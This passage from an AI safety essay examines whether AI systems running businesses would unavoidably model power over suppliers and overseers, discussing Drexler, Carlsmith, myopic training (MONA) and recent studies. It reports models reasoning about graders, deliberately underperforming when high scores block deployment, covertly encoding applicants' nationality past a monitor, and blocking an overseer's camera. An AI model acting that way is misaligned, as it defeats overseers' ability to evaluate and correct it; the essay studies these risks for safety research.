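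This shows that what a model reads about AI affects which option it picks when asked to act as an AI, but not that the filtered model understood shutdown any less well. Each scenario explains the situation and both options, so a model can see what is at stake without prior knowledge of AI. The filtered model may have had fewer stories to imitate. Tice and colleagues similarly attribute their results to the expectations a model learns about how AIs behave. Adding many examples of well-behaved AIs, without removing any text, lowered the rate much further, to 9%.

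Models trained only on old text offer another way to test the idea. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them, with cutoff dates between 1875 and 1930 and up to 13 billion parameters. A model trained only on text up to 1913 has no information about data centres or AI companies, and no blocklist is likely to remove such facts as thoroughly. But the books and newspapers of the time are full of strikes, bankruptcies, elections and coups. Such a model would be a good subject for Carlsmith's questions, reworded to suit the period. For example, what would a clerk lose if his employer locked him out, and how might he prevent it? The published comparison measures how well the models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, so it does not show how well they would answer such questions. If the 1913 model answered them well, that would suggest that removing facts about AI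 takes away only the last step of an inference the model can otherwise make.

An AI could also get the missing facts while it works. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each biothreat question, the models did well. This helps a developer who wants to give the knowledge back to trusted users, but it is a problem for one who wants to keep an AI unaware, because managing anything means reading emails, contracts and news. The problem is worse because, as Carlsmith points out, a system can work out important facts from harmless-looking sources. Cutting off these sources is a separate remedy with its own drawbacks.

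### Designing a drug, and selling it

A small company might want an AI to design a drug for a kidney disease. Its chemists specify that the molecule must block a certain enzyme, survive the stomach, not disturb the heart's rhythm and take no more than eight steps to make. The AI proposes candidates, the laboratory tests them, and the AI uses the results to choose the next batch. It has to plan, because some experiments are worth doing only for the information they provide. But its world model only needs to cover how molecules bind, break down and poison cells. The best molecule to test next would be the same even if the company were a month from bankruptcy, unless someone changed the testing budget.

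Some knowledge of people still gets into the task. The chemists might ask for a drug that works as a single daily pill because patients forget to take three. The AI would receive this only as the length of time the drug must last in the blood, and could meet the requirement without knowing that patients exist. Kumar and Garrabrant call for roughly this arrangement, in which people turn a useful task into one that makes no mention of people.

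If the company wants the AI to get the drug approved and sold, a fair amount of the work is still narrow. An application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows published rules, and a system could assemble thousands of pages and check them against those rules without knowing what the reviewers want. A developer might reasonably build a separate tool for this work.

The narrow approach fails when something happens that the rules do not cover. For example, the FDA might ask for a second trial when the company has money for only half of it. A larger rival might then announce good results for a similar drug, and two of the hospitals in the company's trial might start sending their patients to the rival. The AI could propose applying for a smaller group of patients, raising money from investors who will now want better terms, or selling the rights to a large manufacturer. To choose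 well, it must predict what the FDA would accept, how badly the manufacturer wants the drug, and how that would change if the company waited until its cash was almost gone. Selling the rights would also let the manufacturer decide whether the drug ever reaches patients, and an AI that could not represent that loss of control would advise poorly on the sale.

An AI that plans with a model of what a company gains or loses with money and control meets much of Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness. But the power it has to model is the company's. It could do all this without knowing that it runs on computing hardware or that the managers can replace it, and filtering seems best suited to removing that kind of knowledge. When the work involves other people, the most promising version of the case for narrow knowledge is one in which the AI understands insurers and regulators but knows hardly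 anything about itself.

Restricting the AI's knowledge in this way would be hard to keep up for long. The AI needs the company's accounts to know when the money runs out, and those accounts include the bill for the AI. A developer could fold that bill into a general line for software, but that stops working once the managers discuss by email whether the AI is worth its price, because the same emails contain plans for the next trial that the AI needs to read.

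## The case for dividing open-ended work among narrow systems

The drug company's AI learned too much because one system had to read everything. The company could give the accounts to one system, the trial design to another and the FDA application to a third, so that none of them sees the whole business. Eric Drexler makes a book-length case for organising AI this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

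Drexler describes AI as a collection of services. A service performs a task for someone, such as translating a contract or designing a bridge, within limits on time, money and materials. When a new need comes up, developers build a new service, and AI can do more and more of the building. He sees general intelligence as this ability to keep producing new services, and no single system has to have it. A collection that could quickly supply a competent system for any task would be as capable as an AGI, though no member of it would need a goal beyond its own task.

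Drexler sketches how such services could handle a large engineering design. One program talks with the clients about what they want, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications, storing the useful ones in a shared library. Human engineers divide the work similarly, and Drexler argues that a single AGI would have to do all of these jobs internally. He also expects training to keep each program on its task, because doing anything else would waste computing.

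He then considers medical research, where other writers had warned that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that curing cancer consists of many different jobs, from modelling cells to running clinics, and that he can hardly imagine developers treating them as one task for one system to learn. But his list of those jobs includes allocating resources, managing projects and dealing with competitors and reviewers. A system that divides up a research budget has to know what a project can do with more money and what happens to it without any. If the work is divided, most of the systems don't need this knowledge, but a few still do.

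This is less of a problem for Drexler than it would be for Kumar and Garrabrant, because his argument does not rely on the systems being ignorant. He thinks developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows, and that a translation program, for example, may translate better if it knows a lot about the world. He mainly claims that no part of the collection of systems needs to pursue an overall strategy. Someone could accept this and still think the parts doing the strategic work will model power.

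### Separating the plan from the decision

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of acting. People often divide these among several parties. A web designer works out how to build a site without knowing why the client wants one. A management consultant takes the client's goals and account of the facts and returns a plan that the client may ignore. The doctor of a patient in a coma supplies everything except the patient's wishes. AI could make such divisions cleaner, since a human consultant always brings some ambitions of her own.

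Understanding and planning are the hardest to keep apart, because which facts matter depends on the plan. If the drug company's planning program receives only trial results, it will never propose selling the rights to the drug. If it also receives the bank balance and the manufacturer's letters, it has what it needs to work out who has leverage over whom. Developers can delete those facts afterward, but the program needs them while it plans.

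The program's knowledge of the people it advises may be easier to limit. Suppose it can recommend selling the rights, worth $10 million to the company, or raising money from investors, worth $6 million. The managers dislike selling and would follow that advice one time in five, but would follow advice to raise money nine times in ten. If they reject the advice, the company gains nothing. A program rewarded for what the company actually gains would value the sale at $2 million on average and the fundraising at $5.4 million, and so would recommend raising money. It would earn more reward if it learned to frighten the managers into selling.

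Drexler suggests rewarding advice for how well it would turn out *if the managers followed it*. The sale then wins by $10 million to $6 million, and the program gains nothing by knowing how to persuade anyone. This removes one of the main reasons for an AI to model its overseers, but not all of them, because many plans work only if the managers behave in certain ways afterwards, such as keeping to a budget for two years. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for customers, customers may choose the most appealing advice over the best.

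He wants people to make the strategic choices. AI needs direct control where seconds matter, as in missile guidance and financial trading, but a company usually has days or weeks to decide on a strategy. He argues that an AI able to make an excellent decision could also offer people excellent options. People can approve fast responses in advance. His example is American nuclear strategy, which allows for an immediate counterstrike but which planners have revised over decades.

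His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps this structure. Competing AI models propose plans, humans choose among them with AI critics pointing out problems, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and other systems check the results. Drexler points out that human organisations already work like this, and that they reached the Moon although no single person understood everything involved. But NASA also had administrators whose job was to keep Congress funding it. The programme depended on their understanding of power, even if the engineers who designed the valves did not need it.

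### Carlsmith's modular chief executive

Carlsmith divides a chief executive's long-term planning among four systems. The first predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. The second generates plans that should score well on that prediction. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth splits the plan into subtasks for further systems. He offers this only as a toy example, but each system has a definite job, so we can ask what each would have to know about power. We can take the company to be the drug company with money for half a trial.

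The earnings predictor needs the most knowledge. It has to forecast the manufacturer's behaviour, just as a single AI would before selling the rights. It may also have to score plans that concern the AI itself. An ordinary budget might include another $2 million for the planning system's computing, and predicting the effect on earnings means predicting what the system would do with more computing power, which is the first of Carlsmith's two test questions. Scoring a contingency plan for the weeks after the board switches the system off comes close to answering the second. The predictor would not count as strategically aware on its own, since it only answers questions and doesn't choose actions for their results. But it would contain most of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires.

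The predictor could not make up for a plan generator with almost no knowledge built into it, because there are too many possible plans to score. If a plan consists of 20 choices with five options each, there are about 95 trillion possible plans, and the predictor could score only a tiny fraction of them. Developers would therefore train the generator on the predictor's scores, so that it learned to propose plans that tend to score well. It would learn, for example, to propose finding a rival bidder before negotiating. It might learn this only as a habit, with no model of why the rival matters, and the habit might then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

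The system that predicts the judges' verdict needs to understand power well enough to recognise an abuse of it. Without a concept of control, it might approve a sale that let the manufacturer shelve the drug. It does not need information about how anyone could influence the judges. However, if developers reward the plan generator for getting plans approved, the generator may learn which bad plans the judges tend to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant described this problem with the inspectors of a transit system.

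To divide "sell the rights by June" into separate jobs, the splitter has to know how the jobs depend on each other. A program that gathers the patent documents doesn't need to know why anyone wants them, but a program that negotiates with the manufacturer needs a minimum price and must not reveal how little cash is left. Either the splitter works out these requirements and includes them in the negotiator's instructions, or the negotiator has to work them out itself.

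Carlsmith says that none of the four systems need be trying to raise the company's earnings in a way the judges would accept, but that together they form a system that plans agentically and is strategically aware with respect to that objective. He adds that this is unsurprising, since the designers built the combination to plan. His definition of agentic planning allows a planner to consist of many parts that are not planners themselves.

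Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness is whether attributing it to a system predicts what the system does, and the attribution does so here. If gaining a hold over a supplier would raise earnings, the predictor will give that plan a high score, and the generator will tend to produce it. The combination will favor plans that gain useful kinds of power much as a single planner would, unless the judges' standards prevent it. This answers the possible objection that the necessity claim is impossible to refute because any group of systems that did a chief executive's job would count as strategically aware by definition.

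The division does make a difference to power over the AI's own overseers. Developers could put a filter between the generator and the predictor that discarded every plan to change the AI's budget, permissions or supervision. The combined system would still model the company's leverage over suppliers and buyers, but no part of it would need to work out the consequences of a shutdown. Nobody knows where to put such a filter inside a single neural network. But some plans affect supervision indirectly. Moving the company's records to a cheaper provider might be a harmless saving, or it might leave the board unable to see what the AI is doing. A filter that could tell the difference would need a model of the board's power over the AI, although it wouldn't have to use that model to make plans.

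### Where the strategic model could sit

In the modular chief executive, strategic knowledge ends up in several places. Designers of a real system would have some choice about where to concentrate it. The main options are the component that divides the work, the connections between components, and a human.

The simplest arrangement to build has a single program decide what needs doing and hand out the jobs. It is also the most open to a common objection to Drexler's proposal, that splitting up an intelligent system either leaves out the part that does the hard thinking or leaves it whole inside one of the pieces. If the coordinator has to handle whatever comes up during the year, it needs nearly everything a single AI manager would need, and the narrow systems around it are little more than tools. Overseers can still read the instructions it sends out and limit what each helper can do. The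 arrangement is also fast because nothing has to wait for a person.

The strategic behaviour could instead come from the way the parts interact. A shop might use one program to order from whichever supplier has cut its price most recently, and another to delay each payment until the supplier complains. Neither program models a supplier's finances, but together they would push small suppliers who depend on the shop into accepting low prices and late payment. The shop would be exploiting its leverage although neither program represented that leverage. This is probably not strategic awareness even by Carlsmith's generous standard, because the shop could not adapt if the suppliers formed a cooperative. It is still the hardest arrangement to oversee, because someone who inspected each program would find a sensible rule, and the problem would show up only in the suppliers' accounts. It is also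 as fast as the first arrangement.

Drexler and Carlsmith both warn about unplanned agent-like behaviour, and Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding it as a subject for further study. In the later essay he is more confident, at least about preventing deliberate collusion, because a well-designed system would include critics and monitors with opposing jobs. They could help with two programs that secretly cooperate, but they might miss the combined effect of the ordering and payment programs, which aren't cooperating. To look for that effect, a monitor would need a model of what the shop can do to its suppliers.

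If a human handles the strategy, the programs can work from narrower instructions. A manager who knows why the company must sell by June can ask one program for a list of possible buyers and another for a draft contract, without telling either one why. This arrangement is the easiest to oversee but also the slowest. If the manager spends ten minutes on each decision, 30 decisions take five hours. With 300 decisions a day, they would take 50 hours, so most of the approvals would become a formality. Carlsmith notes that a human step makes a difference only if it really constrains what the whole system does, and he expects pressure to remove slow humans as AI improves.

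Leaving the decision to people also gives less protection if the AI proposes the strategies. To offer a manager five excellent ways of dealing with a hostile rival, a program has to predict how the rival would respond to each, so its options are only as good as its model of power. Drexler's reply about speed therefore does not answer the question about awareness.

Drexler recommends separate systems for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which takes many skills coordinated over a long time. For narrow tasks such as driving or playing board games, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and cause no trouble. In *The Open Agency Model*, he argues that merging planning, strategic decisions, project management and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and only seem simpler. A commenter replied that a closer look might show the reverse, and that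 Drexler was attacking a caricature, since even a "unitary" AI would probably have many components.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result so far from dividing work comes from a late 2025 experiment, reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as disks were added.

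The failures come from small error rates adding up. A model that makes a mistake once in a thousand moves will almost certainly make one within ten thousand. Meyerson and colleagues therefore gave each move to several fresh copies of a language model, which worked independently. Each copy received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a short description of the strategy, and returned one move and the resulting positions. The system accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a fixed number of votes. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong.

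If each copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, an answer that wins by *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With one error per thousand answers, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. A lead of three raises the chance to about 99.9%. These estimates assume that the copies err independently. That was not quite true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. With a lead of three, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly.

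In this experiment, many narrow agents were cheaper and more reliable than one broad agent, which is good evidence against the efficiency claim for work of this kind. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves when each copy of the model makes one move, but exponentially with the number of moves given to each copy. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because it gave reliable answers at the lowest cost among the company models they tested. More advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

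However, the agents were narrow only in the input they received. GPT-4.1 mini is a general language model, so every copy had presumably learned a good deal about money, bosses and elections in training, though the puzzle didn't require it. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small, clearly limited steps would make AI safer by restricting its view of the world and its influence, and that many independent agents would find it harder to collude. The argument about influence is convincing if each agent can only return a move. But small steps restrict an agent's view of the world only by limiting what is in its prompt, and the byproduct claim is about what the model learned before it was prompted.

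The bigger limitation is that people had already divided up the task. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and each step was one move. Meyerson and colleagues say they assumed a definition of a step in advance and were testing execution. They leave insight, meaning the invention of plans and strategies, largely to future work. Classical algorithms solved the puzzle long ago, as *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) also notes, and researchers use it to test whether language models can keep reasoning correctly over a long series of moves. Unlike the puzzle, running a company for a year has no known solution to divide up, and it involves people who react to the company's situation, for example by raising their prices when they learn it is short of cash.

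Meyerson and colleagues did try an early version in which agents work out the division themselves. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones and propose a way to combine the answers. Others vote on which split and combination to use, and the splitting continues until the pieces are small enough to solve directly. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers. This is a real step towards handling problems that nobody has already divided up, but long multiplication has exact rules and an answer that anyone can check immediately. The drug company, by contrast, might wait two years to learn whether it had divided its problem well.

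Voting also does harm when most of the voters are wrong. If each copy has a 40% chance of choosing the right way to split a problem, and the rest all choose the same wrong way, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right choice to about 23%. That could easily happen with a strategic decision, since copies of one model are likely to misjudge a rival in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues say the central question is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small enough steps, or for which finding those steps would take too much computing.

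Even if the work were divided well, the steps in a business would need much longer descriptions than the steps in the puzzle. In the puzzle, the next agent needs only the position of every disk, which fits in a few lines. The agent that answers the manufacturer's latest letter would need to know what the company has already promised, when the money runs out and whether the manufacturer has guessed this. If the agents pass this information along as text, the text is a strategic model that no single agent has to build. An overseer could read it more easily than a model hidden inside a neural network, but the negotiating agent would also read it and plan with it.

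## Long-horizon reinforcement learning and the myopic alternative

Developers can limit the information that reaches a system by filtering its training text or dividing work among narrow systems. They can also choose what to reward. They increasingly build agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In *outcome-based* reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final result of a long sequence of actions, such as whether a finished program works. This gives the model an incentive to use whatever it knows about money, permissions and the people judging it. Myopic training, which rewards each step by itself, might remove that incentive.

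### How a late result changes an early action

Suppose an AI runs a project in 50 steps, and at step 3 it can ask the sponsor for a larger budget. Asking raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The AI gets no reward until after step 50, when it gets 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed.

A common kind of training algorithm compares each run's result with the average, then makes every action in that run more likely if the result was better and less likely if it was worse. Suppose the AI asks for money in half its runs, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the others. Its overall success rate is 55%, so a success counts as +0.45 and a failure as −0.55. Runs with the request average 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = +0.05, and runs without it average −0.05. Over many runs the AI becomes more likely to ask, even though nobody has told it that budgets matter.

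The signal is weak, because the other 49 actions in a run get the same credit as the request. It would take about 200 runs with the request and 200 without before the ten-point difference was twice its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks students why an outcome reward can be too sparse for long chains of reasoning, and this is one reason. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so that the AI's choice at step 3 aims to maximise

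r₃ + γr₄ + γ²r₅ + … + γ⁴⁷r₅₀,

where r₃ is the reward at step 3, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the ten points gained at step 50 are worth about six at step 3. With γ = 0.9 they are worth less than a tenth of a point, and the AI would probably never learn to ask.

If all projects are alike, the AI only needs the habit of asking at step 3. But suppose sponsors differ, so that asking raises the chance of success to 75% with generous sponsors and lowers it to 45% with touchy ones. With equal numbers of each, always asking still gives 60%, but asking only the generous ones gives 62.5%. Outcome reward thus favours anything inside the AI that predicts how a sponsor will react. That predictor could be a detailed picture of the sponsor's finances, or just a link between friendly emails and generosity. The detailed picture leads to more reward only where the simple cue fails, which should happen more often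 as projects become more varied, much as Cotra argued about diverse training.

The same reasoning applies to access. If an AI's database password expires at step 30 and the AI foresees this, it can ask for a renewal at step 25 and avoid losing a week.

The same applies to the overseer. In practice, the reward is someone's judgment that the project succeeded. Suppose 40% of projects fail, and a cleverly worded final report would get one in eight of those accepted. Measured success would rise from 60% to 65%, twice the gain from telling sponsors apart, and the algorithm would reward the accepted failures exactly as it rewards real successes.

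The weakest step in the case for strategic awareness was from leverage over suppliers to power involving the AI's own overseers. Outcome reward gives that step some support, because the overseer determines the model's reward. But the support extends only to the parts of the overseer's behaviour that affect reward during training. For example, if the AI is never switched off in the middle of a project during training, it gets no reward for predicting a shutdown.

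### Models that reason about their graders

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on a period of reinforcement learning in which OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. Over this period, when the model was tested on whether it would behave well, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training had not included tests of this kind.

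OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines a broader pattern in the same training run. "Metagaming" means reasoning about grading or supervision that lies outside the story the model has been given. In one impossible coding task, for example, the model's reasoning mentioned hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. Such reasoning became more common on both behaviour tests and hard engineering tasks. On the engineering tasks, the model never wrote that it was in a test of its behaviour, so it had not simply learned to treat every task as one. The increase was not just due to longer reasoning either, since in a scenario about falsifying logs, the share of cases with metagaming grew while the reasoning stayed about the same length. More recent training runs at OpenAI showed the same trend.

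One of the tests is close to Carlsmith's question about being turned off. The researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training, but it did not increase when they reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. The model apparently thought more about the evaluation when it had a reason to do badly on purpose. It did so in 1.7% of cases at the end of the capabilities training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it, and the researchers think the consequences for deployment were at least part of the motive. However, most of that increase came after the stretch of training they were studying. The prompt also stated the consequence, so the model did not have to foresee it.

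All these figures are based on what the model wrote. After safety training, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped mentioning it. In a sample of ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

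A later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. The experiment used two copies of the same version of o3, each trained on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. With an earlier version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a version from late in the capabilities training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

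The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. During training, the model became more likely to side with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, its choices changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to invented documents.

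This is better evidence than the written reasoning because Højmark and colleagues changed a belief and saw the behaviour change with it. They point out that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, for example through the habit of asking for money at step 3. The late version of o3 had gone beyond such habits. But the experiment covers one family of models before safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. It also concerns only the grader's preferences, and an overseer can affect an AI in other ways.

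Safety training may not have a lasting effect on how much models reason about reward. A passage from OpenAI's research, quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reports that such reasoning also increased when the researchers gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents in a security test seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer.

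Reinforcement learning probably doesn't create this awareness from nothing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models and found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated prompts beginning "You are talking to a real user" from prompts that mention an AI evaluator. In each model's best layer, the same direction also ranked a random pair of one real conversation and one honesty-test question correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

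The developers of the Olmo models publish versions from several stages of training, so the researchers could check when the difference appeared. It was already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It became clearer after fine-tuning on examples of good answers and stayed about the same through the later stages. At least a faint written sign of knowing it was in a test appeared in 0.9% of the larger Olmo model's answers at the base stage and 6.1% after the final stage, which trains it to reason. But the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain such a sign.

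Real conversations and test questions also differ in style, which the probe may partly be detecting. The result still fits the byproduct claim. Models learn the distinction between tests and ordinary use from text, and later training affects how clearly they represent it and how often they mention it. Long capabilities training seems to have strengthened the link between o3's beliefs about its grader and its behavior.

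### Rewarding one step at a time

The best-developed version of myopic training comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In the project, it would replace everything after the first term of the sum above with an overseer's opinion, so that the AI's choice at step 3 aims to maximise

r₃ + A₃,

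where A₃ is the overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action will help later on. No reward from steps 4 to 50 affects what the AI learns about step 3.

If the overseer foresees what the money will do, she might score the request at 0.6 and carrying on without it at 0.5. The AI then learns to ask, probably much sooner than it would from outcomes, because her score arrives at once and doesn't depend on luck in the next 47 steps. If she expects the money to make no difference and mildly dislikes the paperwork, she might score the request at 0.49. The AI then learns not to ask, and the projects keep succeeding half the time. Even if it occasionally asks and succeeds more often when it does, those successes don't change the score for step 3.

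The overseer's ignorance can also be useful. Suppose the extra money raises measured success only because it pays for a consultant who later reviews the project leniently. Outcome reward would teach the AI to ask for the money in this case too. An overseer who doesn't see the connection would give the AI no special credit for hiring the consultant, so training on her approval would give it no reason to set up the trick. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for this situation, in which a plan takes several steps and the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong with it.

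*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* formalises the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA with a diagram of which quantities can affect the AI's reward. An AI has a *control incentive* over a quantity if influencing that quantity could increase its reward. The paper proves that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the task, whereas an agent trained with MONA has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The result describes what the objective rewards, not what the agent knows or how a particular neural network will behave after training.

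Rewarding every step is not enough to make training myopic. In their two experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards at each step for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and then programs that passed them but failed better tests that the researchers withheld. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

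The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass the nationality on to its second step through the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher, it described the loan as small compared with her income. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". The automatic monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality.

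The third experiment gave a simple agent on a small grid the task of pushing one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. The game ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view could score twice. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but the myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box as intended. Blocking the camera is a very small case of gaining power over an overseer, and it benefits the agent only if a later reward can count towards the move that blocks the view.

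### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained on outcomes. Their example is a move AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who scored the move when AlphaGo made it would probably have marked it down. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can still notice and correct most reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers would not want). They propose it for much more capable systems whose plans people can no longer judge.

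How much a developer loses by using MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the true value of each action under the best possible plan, MONA finds an equally good plan. If her approval reflects what would happen with an expert taking over from the next step, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the budget example, the developer loses nothing by using approval if the overseer knows the 60% figure, and ten points if she doesn't. In a real business, the overseer's knowledge of many good moves would fall somewhere between these cases.

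A compromise is to count rewards from the next few steps and rely on approval for the rest. In the grid world, looking further ahead made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but there was still a range in which it did the task without blocking the camera. It's hard to find that range for a task if nobody knows in advance how the agent could game it.

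Approval also takes a lot of labor, because somebody has to score all 50 steps of every project used in training. Developers would therefore want a model that predicts the overseer's approval, but such a model can fail in a way that undoes the method. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, instead of on an opinion about the summary itself. The hidden signals about nationality came back. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, so the developer can't use what happened next, the most obvious source of information, to correct it.

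There has been little follow-up work. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, confirmed from the original team's published data that ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and MONA in none, with MONA behaving as intended 99.9% of the time. He also reran the simplest version of the experiment, which doesn't use a neural network, but not the full training behind those percentages, so his work supports the original account of the data but does not independently replicate the main result.

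Heath's new experiments replaced perfect approval with small models that had learned to predict it. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly did a single run for each setting. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so his results are far from showing that learned approval can produce an agent that is both harmless and competent. Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a long task with a modern language model, which is the case that matters most for running a business.

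### Whether myopic training limits awareness or only its use

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained with MONA may understand a trick and still have no incentive to carry it out. Of Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking, the method mostly affects which plans the system searches for and how far into the future its goals extend. It has little effect on the first condition, the world model.

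MONA may even help to build that model, because the overseer's approval brings back the foresight that MONA removes from the reward. An overseer who understands sponsors will approve requests to generous ones and give low scores to requests to touchy ones, so to score well the AI has to notice the same differences between sponsors that it would have learned from outcome reward. It learns them only as far as the overseer understands them, but an overseer good enough to guide a whole business would understand a great deal about money and leverage.

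The proof about ideal approval shows that if the overseer's approval is perfect, the trained agent acts just like the best long-range planner. Carlsmith's standard is behavioural, so an agent that asks for money at the right time and protects its access would meet it for the company's affairs, even if it had never seen any project's results during training. With less perfect approval, the agent would meet the standard less fully, but it would also be worse at the job.

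The difference lies in plans that the overseer would not endorse. Under outcome reward, one of the best uses of a model of the overseer is to find steps that look harmless now but will weaken her judgement later. MONA gives no credit for the later gain, so an agent trained only with MONA would have no reason to search for such steps. MONA partly serves the purpose of the plan filter in the modular chief executive, but within a single network and without anyone having to define a forbidden plan.

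Under myopic training, the agent still has a reason to model what the overseer will approve of at each step. If a confident tone gets a budget request scored at 0.6 instead of 0.55, training will teach the confident tone. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA leaves this incentive in place, and their control-incentive result includes it. Much of what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 could also fit into a single step, since an agent can write code in the style it thinks its grader prefers without planning past the next reward. Myopic training would probably do little about this kind of awareness and might encourage it, because all of the agent's foresight then depends on pleasing one judge. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about an AI that designs for the inspectors instead of the passengers applies here almost unchanged.

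Pretraining is a separate problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text when Farquhar and colleagues trained it, as any language model used this way would have been. Heidari and colleagues found a trace of the difference between tests and ordinary use in models that had had no reinforcement learning. Methods designed to remove knowledge from a trained model have mostly worked badly, so it would be surprising if myopic training, which isn't designed to remove any, did better. Researchers have also proved that an agent that optimises only for its next result need not contain a world model, but this offers little reassurance when developers start from a model that already has one.

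Such an agent could use its knowledge without any reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs, and that an agent trained myopically can likewise act sensibly over long periods. They cite Ngo's 2020 objection that a system may learn to plan within a single task even if its training optimizes only the next step. A model with a stable character, which it might get from pretraining or from its developers, could pursue aims over many steps because of that character. A developer who told an agent managing a shop to keep it open for a year would be asking for this, however myopic the agent's training had been.

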